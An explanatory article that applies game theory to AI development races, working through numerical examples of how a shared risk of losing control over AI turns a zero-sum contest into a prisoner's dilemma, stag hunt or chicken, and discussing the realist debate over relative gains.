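# Shared catastrophic risk in AI development races: when the contest is zero-sum and when it is not

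## The race, its outcomes and the kinds of game

An AI development race is a contest between firms or states to be the first to build AI far more capable than anything their rivals have. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work and can pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. Researchers often analyse such races with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of that analysis depends on how far the rivals' interests conflict. Rivals have nothing to bargain about when one side's gain is always the other's loss. But if haste might produce an AI that nobody controls and that gravely harms every side, they share an interest in avoiding that outcome even while they compete to be first.

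### The race and its three outcomes

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the argument for racing, which they reconstruct from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not would give an actor a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that lead; and some other actor is already racing, or probably will. They find versions of this argument among the heads of leading AI companies, in the 2024 report of a US congressional commission on China, which urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

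A team in the race can go faster by doing less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a minimal model of this trade-off. Each team has some level of skill at building AI and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that cuts its safety level from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to its score but triples the chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins, from 10% to 30%.

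Some supporters of racing argue that slowing down would not improve safety much, because safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems and slower development would also slow their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

A two-sided race of this kind can end in three ways: side A wins and controls the AI it has built, side B does, or there is a loss of control, where no human party governs the AI and all sides suffer grave harm. Armstrong and colleagues assign a team a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's victory as just as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. They leave aside enmity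 above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Three outcomes are a simplification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers other than loss of control, including a preventive war by a state that fears falling behind and deliberate misuse by whoever holds control. A race might also end with no outright winner.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

To model the race as a game, an analyst lets each side choose either to race, developing at full speed with less safety work, or to restrain, slowing down so that safety work keeps up. The two sides' choices make four combinations. For each combination, each side has a payoff, a number that expresses how much it values the result.

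Although the order of the payoffs is enough for some purposes, their size also matters in an AI race because neither choice leads to a certain result. Racing may raise a side's chance of winning and also the chance of a loss of control, so the payoff for "both race" is an average of the payoffs from the three outcomes above, weighted by their probabilities.

A choice is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the other side does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either side, as the prisoner's dilemma will show.

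### Pure conflict and mixed motives

A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and zero-sum if that total is zero. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling puts Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate. Each must decide whether to get off at the next station. Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. If the prize is worth 1, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the total is always 1. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes the total zero but gives neither man a reason to choose differently, which is why people use "zero-sum" loosely for both kinds of game.

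In a strictly competitive game, whenever one player prefers one outcome, or gamble over outcomes, to another, the other player has the opposite preference. The players' payoffs need not add up to the same total in every outcome. Suppose Holmes still gets 1 for escaping and 0 for being caught, but Moriarty gets 10 for catching him and 4 for missing him. The payoffs now total 10 if Holmes is caught and 5 if he escapes, but the two men's interests are still exactly opposed. Only Moriarty's scale has changed, and subtracting 4 from his payoffs and then dividing by 6 makes the total constant again.

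Every strictly competitive game can be made zero-sum by rescaling the players' payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann asserted this in 1987 without giving a proof, and Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved it for games with finitely many choices in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. The argument is simple when every gamble over the outcomes is available. For any middling outcome, some gamble between the first player's best and worst outcomes is exactly as good for that player. In a strictly competitive game the second player must also be indifferent between that gamble and the middling outcome. An outcome that is a given fraction of the way from worst to best for the first player is therefore the same fraction of the way from best to worst for the second. The hard part of the proof concerns games in which the only gambles are those the players create by randomising separately.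 Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the result to a wider class, including games with infinitely many choices.

The words "all gambles" matter because, as Khan and colleagues warn, opposed rankings of outcomes that involve no chance need not stay opposed once chance comes in. Suppose two heirs dispute an estate, and each values the whole of it at 4, half at 3 and none at 0. They rank the three possible divisions in exactly opposite orders. Yet a coin toss for the whole estate is worth 2 to each on average, and an even split is worth 3, so both prefer the split. An AI race is a gamble from start to finish, so the fact that each side hopes to win and hopes the other will not does not show that the race is zero-sum.

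In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In another version of the train story, both men gain if they get off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other. Schelling thought that nearly all interesting international conflicts were of this sort. He considered pure conflict a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He took winning to mean gaining by one's own values, which a side can do by bargaining or by avoiding mutual damage. The common interest may be no more than a shared wish to avert disaster. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him that before reading the book he had thought conflict and common interest could coexist but were essentially separable.

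In a game of pure conflict, a promise or a signal is useless, because if it helps the sender it must hurt the receiver, who does best to ignore it. Even threats need some overlap of interests. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion depends on finding a bargain that leaves the victim better off complying. Two enemies who each took the other's pain as their greatest delight would simply hurt each other.

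### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

Which mixed-motive game a race resembles depends on how each side ranks the four combinations of choices. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes three games in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, while each would rather be the only one to race than the only one to hold back. (His words for the two choices are "cooperate" and "defect".)

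| Game | A side's ranking, best first | Best reply if the rival restrains | Best reply if the rival races | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | restrain | race | both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | race alone, both restrain, restrain alone, both race | race | restrain | one races, the other restrains |

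Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells who can each confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the view that an equilibrium is the natural solution of a game.

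The other two games each differ from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in the ranking of outcomes. Swapping the top two gives the stag hunt. Hunters who surround a stag will eat well if they all hold their positions, but if any one of them leaves to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes. Nobody wants to leave if the rest stay, but a hunter who doubts the others has reason to go after the rabbit, so the obstacle is mistrust rather than temptation. Swapping the bottom two gives chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse than the shame of swerving, so a driver who is sure that the other will keep going does best to swerve.

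Oye also describes a fourth game, Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. An agreement to restrain then cannot benefit both sides. Oye advises anyone who observes a conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common gain. He takes this advice from *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner 1983), which argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The warning also applies to AI races, because a ranking of outcomes is an assumption about what the parties want, and a story that fits the ranking is not evidence for it.

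### Why the race looks constant-sum

Suppose the winner of the race takes everything and the loser gets nothing, so that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If side A's chance of winning is *p*, A's expected payoff is *p* and side B's is 1 − *p*. The total is 1 however fast either side goes. Under these assumptions, any precaution that delays one side, such as a month-long safety test, lowers that side's expected payoff and raises its rival's by the same amount.

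The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1 only if the race is certain to have a winner, which it isn't once a loss of control is possible. If each side cares about its own result, both would rather toss a coin for the prize than have nobody win it. How much this shared preference should change their behaviour depends on how much worse a loss of control is than defeat.

The gap between winning and coming second may also be smaller than this picture assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in capability would let a developer dominate a rival only slightly behind. A decisive advantage may require a long lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. If second place is worth something, the two sides' combined payoff can depend on how they run the race.

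### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about AI races often conflate the claims that the game is strictly competitive, that racing is a dominant strategy, and that the rivals will race. None of these claims implies either of the others.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that racing can be dominant even when a game is not strictly competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a matrix in which each side gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Racing is dominant because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Yet both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and in a strictly competitive game two sides never both prefer one outcome to another. In a constant-sum game between two interchangeable sides, each would get half the total whether both restrained or both raced, so a joint slowdown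 could gain them nothing. Proving that racing is dominant therefore does not show that there is nothing to negotiate, since in the prisoner's dilemma an enforceable agreement to restrain leaves both sides better off.

Strict competition does not make racing a dominant strategy either. Holmes and Moriarty are in pure conflict, but neither has a dominant strategy. Holmes wants to leave the train at a different station from Moriarty, and Moriarty wants to leave at the same one as Holmes, so each man's best choice depends on what the other does.

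Payoffs only partly determine whether the rivals will race. Racing is not dominant in a stag hunt, but a government may still race out of mistrust alone, or because it has misjudged the payoffs. The argument that players in a prisoner's dilemma will confess assumes that they play only once. Rivals who expect to meet again, or who can make binding commitments, may hold back even where racing is dominant in a single round.

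Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute both the claim that racing is the dominant strategy and the forecast that a rival will race. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the catastrophic risks of a race. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 is more than the 0 a side gets by restraining alone. But they add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If that put the payoff for mutual racing below 0, the game would become chicken. They also wrote in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was yet under way, and that no actor should treat a rival's racing as certain when its own behaviour helps to determine it. Their judgement that no race was under way rests on a narrow definition, under which an actor races only if the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about AI development. A company that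 hurries for revenue would not count, though it might cut the same corners on safety.

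## How a shared catastrophe changes the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken by lowering the payoff for mutual racing, and they ask readers to attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order. In an AI race, that order depends on the probabilities of the three outcomes and on how bad each side thinks a loss of control would be. Calculating the payoffs from these probabilities and judgments shows when rivals have a common interest and how strong it must be to change what they do.

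### When the race is still constant-sum

Count victory as 1 and defeat as 0 for each side, and let *kA* and *kB* be the values that A and B put on a loss of control, measured on the same scale. A value of 0.5 means that a side places a loss of control halfway between defeat and victory. A negative value means that it thinks a loss of control worse than defeat. Whatever the two sides do, the race amounts to a gamble in which A wins with some probability *a*, B wins with probability *b*, and a loss of control happens with the remaining probability *r*. A's expected payoff is *a* + *r* × *kA*, and B's is *b* + *r* × *kB*. Since *a* + *b* = 1 − *r*, the two payoffs add up to

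1 − *r* × (1 − *kA* − *kB*).

This total is the same for every gamble only if *kA* + *kB* = 1. Otherwise, it changes with the risk of catastrophe.

Rescaling the payoffs cannot make the other cases zero-sum. Adler and colleagues proved that strictly competitive games are just rescaled zero-sum games. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a zero-sum game, all the points lie on one downward-sloping line, and they still do after any rescaling. In the race, the two victories are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a catastrophe lies on the same line only if its two payoffs add up to 1.

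For equal rivals, this means that each must value a loss of control at exactly one half, the same as a coin toss for the prize. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, both sides would need an enmity of 2, twice the highest value they considered. At that level, each team values a rival's success as far below a disaster as it values its own success above one. Unequal rivals could also meet the condition, for instance if A valued a loss of control at 0.9, nearly as good as victory, and B valued it at 0.1, nearly as bad as defeat.

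If *kA* and *kB* add up to less than 1, there are contests that both sides prefer to catastrophe. A prefers a contest to catastrophe if its chance of winning is above *kA*. B prefers it if its own chance is above *kB*, meaning that A's chance is below 1 − *kB*. With values of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, both prefer any contest in which A has between a 30% and an 80% chance of winning. The two sides still rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, since each puts catastrophe between its own victory and its rival's. Khan and colleagues warn against concluding from such rankings that the sides have no common interest. If the two values add up to more than 1, the common interest is perverse, because both sides would prefer catastrophe to some of the same contests.

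A loss of control that gravely harms everyone should be no better than losing the race, so from here on both sides value it at −*c*, where *c* measures how much worse it is than losing. At *c* = 0 the two are equally bad, and at *c* = 1 catastrophe is as far below losing as losing is below winning. With these payoffs, both sides prefer any contest in which each has some chance of winning to catastrophe, and their combined payoff is 1 − *r* × (1 + 2*c*). They can raise this total only by lowering the risk, so a race whose risk they could not affect would be constant-sum, however terrible the catastrophe.

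### From a common interest to a reason for restraint

Rivals may race even if they all want to avoid a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a United States that is about to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. The US government expects a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the government considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will build ASI, because doing so halves the chance of a bad outcome.

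The conclusion depends on that government's catastrophe cost being zero. Suppose a Chinese ASI would carry the same 10% risk, and the United States values a world without ASI as highly as victory. If *c* is the catastrophe cost, building is then worth 0.9 − 0.1*c* and waiting 0.8 − 0.02*c*, so building is better only if *c* is below 1.25.

The example has one decision-maker and treats the rival's conduct as a fixed probability. To see how two sides' choices interact, suppose two equally matched sides each choose once between racing and restraint. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins 80% of the contests that end without a loss of control. Restraint slows the contest without ending it, so one side still wins if both choose restraint. The probability of a loss of control is 0 if neither races, 0.2 if one does and 0.3 if both do. These numbers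 are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Choices | Risk of losing control | Payoff from racing | Payoff from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| One races | 0.2 | 0.64 − 0.2*c* | 0.16 − 0.2*c* |
| Both race | 0.3 | 0.35 − 0.3*c* | – |

Everyone races in the bottom row, so the only payoff there is the 0.35 − 0.3*c* that each racer gets. The other entries are calculated the same way. For example, a lone racer wins 80% of the time in the 80% of cases that end safely, which gives 0.64, and loses *c* in the other 20%, for a payoff of 0.64 − 0.2*c*.

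If the rival restrains, racing pays as long as 0.64 − 0.2*c* is more than 0.5, which holds while *c* is below 0.7. If the rival races, racing pays as long as 0.35 − 0.3*c* is more than 0.16 − 0.2*c*, which holds while *c* is below 1.9. The type of game therefore depends on the catastrophe cost:

- Below 0.7, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 0.7 and 1.9, each side wants to do whatever the other does, and the game is a stag hunt.
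- Above 1.9, restraint is dominant.

Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in all three bands, so a shared catastrophe gives them a common interest even at *c* = 0. But in this example, neither side has a reason to hold back when its rival does until loss of control is worse than defeat by 70% of the gap between winning and losing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a "non-negligible probability" of disaster is enough to make the race a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Here a 20% probability is not enough at low values of *c*, although they also count war and domestic tyranny among the dangers of building ASI.

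These boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. If a lone racer ran a 1% risk of losing control instead of 20%, *c* would have to exceed 29 before a side preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. So for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, the game is a stag hunt only if they also think catastrophe would be enormously bad. Making a head start less valuable has the opposite effect. If a lone racer still ran a 20% risk but won only 60% of the safe outcomes, its payoff at *c* = 0 would be 0.48, less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma at any catastrophe cost. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar sequence in a race that unfolds over time. As the hazard rises, the equilibria change from racing only, to both racing and pacing, to pacing only.

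### Separating the shared interest from the rivalry

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits any two-player game into two simpler ones. In the shared part, both players get the average of their two payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the rivalry part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two parts gives back the original game.

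A short companion paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), illustrates the split with two hot-dog vendors who can each set up at a beach or an airport. If one takes the beach and the other the airport, they earn $600 and $80 respectively. The shared part is $340 each, and the rivalry part is $260 for the vendor at the beach and minus $260 for the one at the airport.

Applied to the race at *c* = 1, in the stag hunt band, the split looks like this:

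| Choices | Payoffs (A, B) | Shared part, each | Rivalry part (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| A races alone | 0.44, −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24, −0.24 |
| B races alone | −0.04, 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.24, 0.24 |
| Both race | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0, 0 |

A side that switches from restraint to racing gains 0.24 in the rivalry part of the game whatever its rival does, so racing would be dominant if that part were the whole game. The same switch lowers the side's payoff in the shared part, where restraint is dominant, by an amount that depends on the rival. If the rival restrains, the loss is 0.30, which is more than the gain, so the side does better to restrain as well. If the rival is already racing, the loss is only 0.15, so the side does better to race.

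A loss of control hurts both sides equally, so the harm from catastrophe appears only in the shared part of the payoffs. A worse catastrophe therefore makes racing more harmful without changing the rivalry gain, which is what a side gains by outrunning its rival. Each side's racing reduces the shared part by the risk it adds multiplied by 0.5 + *c*, where 0.5 is the average share of the prize lost in a catastrophe and *c* is the additional harm. Racing is in a side's interest when the rivalry gain is larger than this reduction. With a rivalry gain of 0.24, the boundary is at *c* = 0.7 if racing adds 0.2 to the risk, and at *c* = 1.9 if it adds 0.1.

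The split requires a common unit for the two sides' payoffs. Kalai and Kalai assume that payoffs are money the players can transfer to each other. Winning an AI race does not fit that assumption well, so the table treats the gap between winning and losing as equally large for both sides. Counting B's gap double would change the split but not either side's best replies. If a loss of control hurt one side more than the other, some of that harm would also enter the rivalry part.

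### Why the middle band can become chicken

Suppose instead that the probability of a loss of control is 0.1 if one side races and 0.4 if both do, with everything else the same. A lone racer gets 0.72 − 0.1*c*, its restrained rival gets 0.18 − 0.1*c*, and each side gets 0.3 − 0.4*c* if both race. Racing is now the better choice against a restrained rival if *c* is below 2.2, but against a racing rival only if *c* is below 0.4.

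The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 0.4, and restraint is the dominant strategy above 2.2. Between these values, the game is chicken, because each side prefers to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races.

The two examples produce different games because they differ in whether the first or the second side to race adds more risk. The rivalry gain from racing is the same whether or not the rival races, so only the added risk can make a side's best choice depend on what the other does. In the original example, the first side to race adds 20 percentage points of risk and the second adds 10, so a side has most reason to hold back while its rival is also holding back, which produces a stag hunt. In the new example, the first adds 10 and the second adds 30, so a side has most reason to hold back once its rival has started racing, which produces chicken. If both add the same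 amount, the game passes directly from the prisoner's dilemma to dominant restraint, with no middle band.

In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) show why a second careless party often adds less risk than the first. In their main example, airlines decide whether to pay for baggage screening, and a bomb can reach a plane in the airline's own bags or in bags transferred from another airline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline has a 10% chance of losing a plane worth 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags if it doesn't screen them, and a 20% chance of losing it to a transferred bomb if the other airline doesn't screen. Screening is worth 100 to the airline if the other also screens, but only 80 if the other does not, because a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway in a fifth of cases. If screening costs 90, each airline will pay for it only if the other does, so "everyone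 screens" and "nobody screens" are both equilibria.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race if each racer independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk with two racers is then 36%, not 40%, because both would have caused it in 4% of cases, and those cases count only once. The second racer adds 16 percentage points, slightly fewer than the first racer's 20, and the example has a narrow stag hunt band from 0.7 to 1.0. The gap between the risk added by the first racer and the second is larger if only the winner's AI can escape control and a restrained winner's AI never does. A lone racer who wins 80% of the time then brings 80% of the risk that two racers would.

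Risk could also grow faster than this. A lone racer with a comfortable lead can use some of it for safety work, but two racers running level cannot. Katzke and Futerman describe a close race in which nearly all resources go into building ASI and no safety buffer remains. If accidents happen this way, adding the second racer creates most of the danger, and the game is closer to chicken. Heal and Kunreuther draw a similar contrast between precautions. A household has more reason to buy a burglar alarm when a neighbour has a visible one, because the household becomes a likelier target, whereas a person has less reason to get vaccinated when other people are vaccinated.

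### What restraint needs in each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, good intentions and clear communication do not remove the temptation to race. Removing it requires a change in the payoffs. At *c* = 0.5 in the original example, a side that expects its rival to show restraint gains 0.04 by racing (0.54 against 0.50), and a side that expects its rival to race gains 0.14 (0.20 against 0.06). An expected penalty for racing of between 0.04 and 0.14 would therefore turn the game into a stag hunt, and a larger one would make restraint dominant. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so a penalty of 0.1 with a 50% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 0.05.

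An enforceable agreement to share the prize would also help, because a smaller gap between winning and losing has the same effect on the game as a worse catastrophe. If the winner had to give the loser 0.2, winning would be worth 0.8 and losing 0.2, a gap of 0.6. A loss of control would still be worth −0.5, which is 0.7 below losing. The catastrophe cost, measured in units of the gap, would therefore rise from 0.5 to about 1.2, which is inside the stag hunt band.

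Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is stuck in this kind of game, where racing is dominant although everyone would gain from mutual restraint. He thinks restraint would be harder to enforce than it was for nuclear weapons. He also considers many actors instead of two. As their number grows, each one's restraint does less to reduce the common danger, while the temptation to race stays as strong. That would raise the boundaries in the example. But a shared risk does not by itself settle whether racing is dominant. Anyone who accepts the two-sided example and puts the catastrophe cost at 1 has to reject Dasdan's premise that racing is dominant.

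In the stag hunt, a side needs some confidence that its rival will hold back, and the confidence it needs falls as the catastrophe cost *c* rises. At *c* = 1, a side that holds back gains 0.06 compared with racing if its rival also holds back, and loses 0.09 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 60%. This threshold is about 85% at *c* = 0.8 and 20% at *c* = 1.5.

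Katzke and Futerman propose a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly binds itself to hold back if the other does. In a stag hunt, this gives the other side a reason to make the same commitment, but in a prisoner's dilemma the other side would still do better by racing while the first held back. A public statement is a weak form of commitment because a government that breaks it loses some credibility. With more than two parties, assurance may spread from a single actor. Heal and Kunreuther show that one firm can be so strategically placed that its switch to precaution makes precaution worthwhile for all the others.

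In chicken, the sides have to agree on who yields. At *c* = 1 in the modified example, a lone racer gets 0.62 and its restrained rival gets 0.08, but each gets −0.10 if both race. Once it is clear who will race, neither side has a reason to change course. Before then, each would like the other to yield and may try to look too committed to stop. If both succeed, both race, which is the worst outcome for each. Even when only one side races, there is a 10% risk of losing control, and the two sides together get 0.70, compared with 1 if both restrained. But joint restraint needs enforceable terms, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side would be tempted to race alone for 0.62 instead of 0.50.

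Compensation can make yielding easier to accept. In the vendors' game, Kalai and Kalai recommend that the vendor with the higher profit per customer take the beach alone and pay the other $160. They then earn $440 and $240, compared with $300 and $100 if they compete for the beach. Such a bargain requires a binding contract and a means of compensation. Rivals in an AI race might offer access to the finished technology or security guarantees, but the side that yielded would need a way to collect from a winner that might by then be far stronger.

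A side that believes the catastrophe cost is high enough to make restraint dominant will hold back without a treaty or trust, but its rival may put the cost lower. Suppose that in the original example A puts it at 2.5 and B at 0.5. A restrains and B races, whatever each expects of the other, and the risk of losing control is 20%. Reassuring B about A's intentions would achieve nothing, because B would race even against a restrained rival. Evidence that persuaded B to put the cost above 0.7 would stop it from racing, since A is holding back anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly lopsided result from unequal capabilities, with a frontrunner that pauses and a laggard that races.

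## Payoff assumptions that make the race strictly competitive again

Rivals share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe only under certain assumptions, and someone who thinks an AI race is zero-sum can reject those assumptions in at least six ways. We can test each one with the running example, in which a lone racer wins 80% of the contests that end safely, and the risk of a loss of control is 0 if neither side races, 0.2 if one does and 0.3 if both do. At a catastrophe cost of 1, the game is a stag hunt. The table starts from that case, changes one assumption at a time and shows the two sides' combined payoff.

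| Assumption | Both restrain | One races | Both race | Strictly competitive? | Racing dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, *c* = 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Only the lead over the rival counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| The risk is 0.3 whatever anyone does | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Catastrophe is impossible | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Defeat is as bad as catastrophe (*c* = 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | no | yes |
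| Each side thinks its own AI safe and its rival's ruinous | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Catastrophe harms only side B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | for A only |

Five of the six changes make racing dominant for both sides, but only four of them remove the common interest.

### Only the lead counts

If each side cares only about its relative payoff, meaning its own payoff minus its rival's, then mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0, while a lone racer gets 0.48 and its rival gets −0.48. The harm from a catastrophe no longer affects these payoffs, because both sides suffer it equally and it cancels in the subtraction. Catastrophe therefore counts as a draw, halfway between victory at 1 and defeat at −1, which is the value that makes a race between equal rivals constant-sum. The result does not depend on the numbers used here. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* shows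 that the relative-payoff versions of symmetric two-player games are exactly the symmetric two-player zero-sum games.

The argument that states behave this way comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains how states act by the lack of any authority above them. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that when insecure states could gain from cooperating, they must ask "Who will gain more?", because the one that gains more may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this argument against scholars who thought that international institutions could overcome the obstacles to cooperation. He called states "defensive positionalists". Some may want to outrank the others, he wrote, but all fear that a partner's larger gain will make the partner stronger. A state may therefore turn down an agreement that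 would bring it a large gain. Among Grieco's opponents, Robert Keohane limited this worry to goods such as status, and Charles Lipson limited it to security relationships. Even under Lipson's limit, the worry could still arise in a race between great powers for a decisive advantage.

Few people think that states care only about the lead, so we can subtract *w* times the rival's payoff from each side's own, where *w* runs from 0 (no interest in the rival's result) to 1 (only the lead counts). At *c* = 1, a side facing a restrained rival gets 0.44 + 0.04*w* if it races and 0.5 − 0.5*w* if it restrains too, so racing is better when *w* is above 1/9. Racing was already better against a racing rival, so any weight above 1/9 turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

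The game is still not zero-sum. Mutual restraint is worth 0.5 × (1 − *w*) to each side and mutual racing 0.05 × (1 − *w*), so both prefer mutual restraint for every *w* below 1. In Kalai and Kalai's split, the weight multiplies the shared part of the payoffs by 1 − *w* and the rivalry part by 1 + *w*. The shared part disappears only at *w* = 1. A modest concern for relative position can therefore make racing dominant even though both sides could still gain by negotiating mutual restraint.

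Grieco's own formula cannot give *w* = 1. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) presents it as a state's own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where *k* is the state's sensitivity to that gap. Multiplying this out and dividing by 1 + *k* gives the formula above, with *w* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*). A weight of 1/9 requires a *k* of only 1/8, but no finite *k* gives a weight of 1.

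Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined when relative gains matter. He accepted that they impede cooperation between two actors, but found that they matter much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. At *c* = 1, the running example is a stag hunt close to the border with the prisoner's dilemma, so a small weight on relative gains is enough to make racing dominant. At *c* = 5, the weight has to exceed about 0.64. Having more competitors may help less in an AI race than in trade, because two states that lower tariffs between themselves can both gain on the states outside their agreement, whereas two that slow their AI development lose ground to any outsider that does not.

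Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. If a government fears its rival's lead because of what the rival could do with it, then in a model of the race, the gap between the government's payoffs for winning and losing already includes that fear. Subtracting the rival's payoff from the government's own would count the fear twice.

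*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) continued the argument. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, which he said did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. A later essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), argues that the distinction "obscures more than it reveals". Its example is the 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after 1962. India got less than it wanted, a relative loss, and any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit. An AI race also combines a contest that only one side can win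 with a benefit both sides share if there is no catastrophe.

Lieshout's objection to Grieco seems the most damaging one here. Grieco's condition for cooperation compares the two partners' gains but leaves out what would happen without an agreement. Lieshout writes that a state may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does, but will still join the alliance if that saves it from certain destruction. Loss of control over AI is this kind of alternative to an agreement. Waltz held that states can safely pursue other goals only once their survival is assured. On his view, states care about relative position because they care about survival, so concern for position is a poor reason to be indifferent to a catastrophe that might destroy both states.

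### A risk that nobody can change

The race is also constant-sum if the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on what the two sides choose. If that risk is always 0.3, a lone racer gets 0.56 − 0.3*c*, its rival gets 0.14 − 0.3*c*, and each side gets 0.35 − 0.3*c* if they make the same choice. The payoffs always total 0.7 − 0.6*c*. Each side gains 0.21 by racing, whatever its rival does. A worse catastrophe lowers both sides' payoffs but doesn't change that gain.

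If making AI safe requires help from advanced AI, a slowdown would delay that help along with the danger and might leave the total risk about the same. One supporting argument for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, is that highly capable systems could do safety research as well as serve as its subjects. OpenAI's plan for alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as intended, relied on building an automated researcher of roughly human ability and using it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind has also stressed the potential of future AI to improve human oversight.

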